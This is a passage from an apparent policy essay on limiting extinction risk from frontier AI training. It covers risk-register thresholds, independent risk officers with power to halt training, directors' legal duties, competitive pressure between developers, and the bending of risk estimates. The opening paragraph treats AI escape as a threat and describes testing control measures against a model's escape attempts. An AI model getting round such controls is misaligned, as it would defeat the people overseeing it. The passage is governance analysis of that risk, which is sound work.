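It could still change the plan by training a less ambitious model, which might lower the high estimate for the first step from 50% to 5%. If it could also show that its controls fail no more than 5% of the time, the high estimate for all four steps would be 1 in 20,000, and training could go ahead. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to test the controls against 59 escape attempts and have them stop every one. The result would hold only for a model no better at escaping than the one in the trials, so the entry needs a stop condition as well as an approval.

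### Who can stop the work

The new entry would achieve little if the head of product could overrule the chief risk officer. Other industries give the people responsible for safety and risk more independence. US rules require that the people who check quality at nuclear plants report to a level of management high enough to keep them independent of cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. The largest American banks must have a chief risk officer who reports to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. At US rocket launches, a range safety officer has traditionally had the power to destroy a rocket that veers off course, whoever owns it.

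An AI developer could give its risk officer similar power by letting only the board dismiss the officer and by keeping launch bonuses out of the officer's pay. One person should be able to stop a training run, but restarting it should take several. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for internal auditors as another check. They normally report to the board on whether other departments, including the risk function, do what they say they do.

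Directors have the authority to create such a post, and company law gives them wide discretion in using it. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may protect outsiders when this also serves shareholders in the long run, and courts seldom second-guess an honest business decision. A board could easily defend stopping a project because it might kill everyone, including the company's customers.

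The law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks, but it does much less to make them stop a dangerous activity. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose listeria outbreak killed three people, because the complaint described a board with no system for overseeing food safety. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors on similar grounds and settled for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing because the directors owed the duty to the company rather than to the passengers.

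In a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, directors must also weigh the public's interests. But Delaware law treats them as having done so if their decision was informed and free of conflicts of interest, and if at least one person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A board that let the hypothetical training run go ahead at a risk of 1 in 200 could point to possible cures for cancer and would probably meet this test. Any AI developer, whether or not it is a public benefit corporation, could write the probability limit into its charter, so that directors who ignored the limit would be breaking a definite rule.

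Outside evaluators would supply some of the evidence and check the rest. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought developers should produce the basic risk model and outsiders with their own information should challenge it. They thought an organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't later audit that developer. They also wanted legal protection for anyone who reports a danger in good faith before there is a fix. One model is NASA's confidential system for aviation safety reports, which exists because airlines were reluctant to report directly to their regulator.

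Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to tell its regulator, which might have the power to veto the project. Existing law offers little of this. Anterola and colleagues point out that California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework but not for breaching a limit that applies to all developers.

### Why one company would lose ground by acting alone

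Of twelve safety policies that the evaluator METR compared in 2025, nine included conditions for halting a model's release and eight included conditions for halting its development. But the three leading companies say that their own restraint isn't enough. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind saying that its framework would protect society only if other developers did as much.

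Suppose two developers each plan to train one model with a 1-in-200 chance of killing everyone. The total risk is about 1%. If the first developer adopts the new risk register entry and cuts its model's risk to 1 in 20,000, the total falls to about 0.5%. But if the safer model is weaker and arrives late, the second developer may take the first one's customers and use the revenue to train another dangerous model, which would bring the total back to about 1%.

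Many companies now report marginal risk, the amount that a model adds to some starting level, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they choose different starting levels. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, any one of which would be enough for a terrorist to build a weapon. Each can truthfully report that its model adds almost nothing, because the other four are already on sale. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to. A shared rule could avoid this by making every company measure risk against a world without any of the five models.

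American reactor owners managed to police one another, and Trout credits peer pressure, the knowledge that one accident would ruin the public's trust in them all, and a constant threat of regulation. An accident at one AI developer could also ruin trust in the others. But AI developers compete much harder than regional electric utilities did, and some are in countries that don't cooperate on safety, so policing one another would have to depend more on the threat of regulation.

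### Objections to the numbers, and to who sets them

An entry of "1 in 20,000" looks more scientific than it is. The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a melted core at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, but American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total when Three Mile Island partially melted down. Participants at the AI workshop feared a similar false sense of accuracy, and thought that adding detail to a model could make that problem worse.

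But the reactor study was useful even though its headline number looked wrong. By working through the steps, engineers found that small leaks and operator mistakes mattered more than the giant pipe break regulators had concentrated on, and a small leak and operator mistakes later caused the accident at Three Mile Island. An AI developer could learn from the weak steps in its event tree in the same way, even if it didn't trust the total. The company needs to know only whether its high estimate is above or below 1 in 10,000, and in the invented case the estimate missed that limit by a factor of 50. When the estimate is close to the limit, nobody knows which side the risk is on, and under the rule the company waits.

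I find the danger that companies will bend the figures more worrying.

A manager who wants to train the model has an incentive to lower a guess from 10% to 1%, and Koessler and colleagues count this among the main arguments against risk thresholds. Nuclear power offers an example in Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Watts Bar's calculated chance of an accident was about 13 times Sequoyah's, but after some recalculation it was only twice as high, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019). The recalculation may have been honest, but an outsider who sees only the results can't tell. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the British safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, makes a similar complaint about the tolerability limits.

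Companies can make risk estimates harder to skew. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each step, so that no single assessor can steer the total. A company could also publish its limit before it makes the estimates, and use the outside teams' high figure whenever it exceeds its own. Jackson and colleagues mention assigning evaluators at random, so that a developer couldn't choose a friendly one. These measures wouldn't stop a determined fraud, but with the present register a company can understate a risk without fraud, because "rare" can mean almost anything.

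Another objection is that governments, not companies, should decide how much extinction risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit. But a government would still need estimates from the people who know the model, and American terrorism insurance shows how the work could be divided. Each year the US Treasury writes a detailed hypothetical attack and requires insurers to estimate their losses from it, as Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain in AI Frontiers. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that hits data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. More than 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

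Carpenter and colleagues want the same exercise for AI catastrophes. It would have to change to cover extinction, because the Treasury asks insurers how much they would pay, not how likely the attack is, and every insurer could correctly answer that it would pay nothing. A version for AI developers could ask each company to estimate the number of deaths and the probability of each step leading to them, and to give its evidence. Because the companies would be estimating the same event, a regulator could question one whose figure was a hundred times lower than the rest. The regulator could also hold them all to the same limit, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, at least among developers in its jurisdiction.
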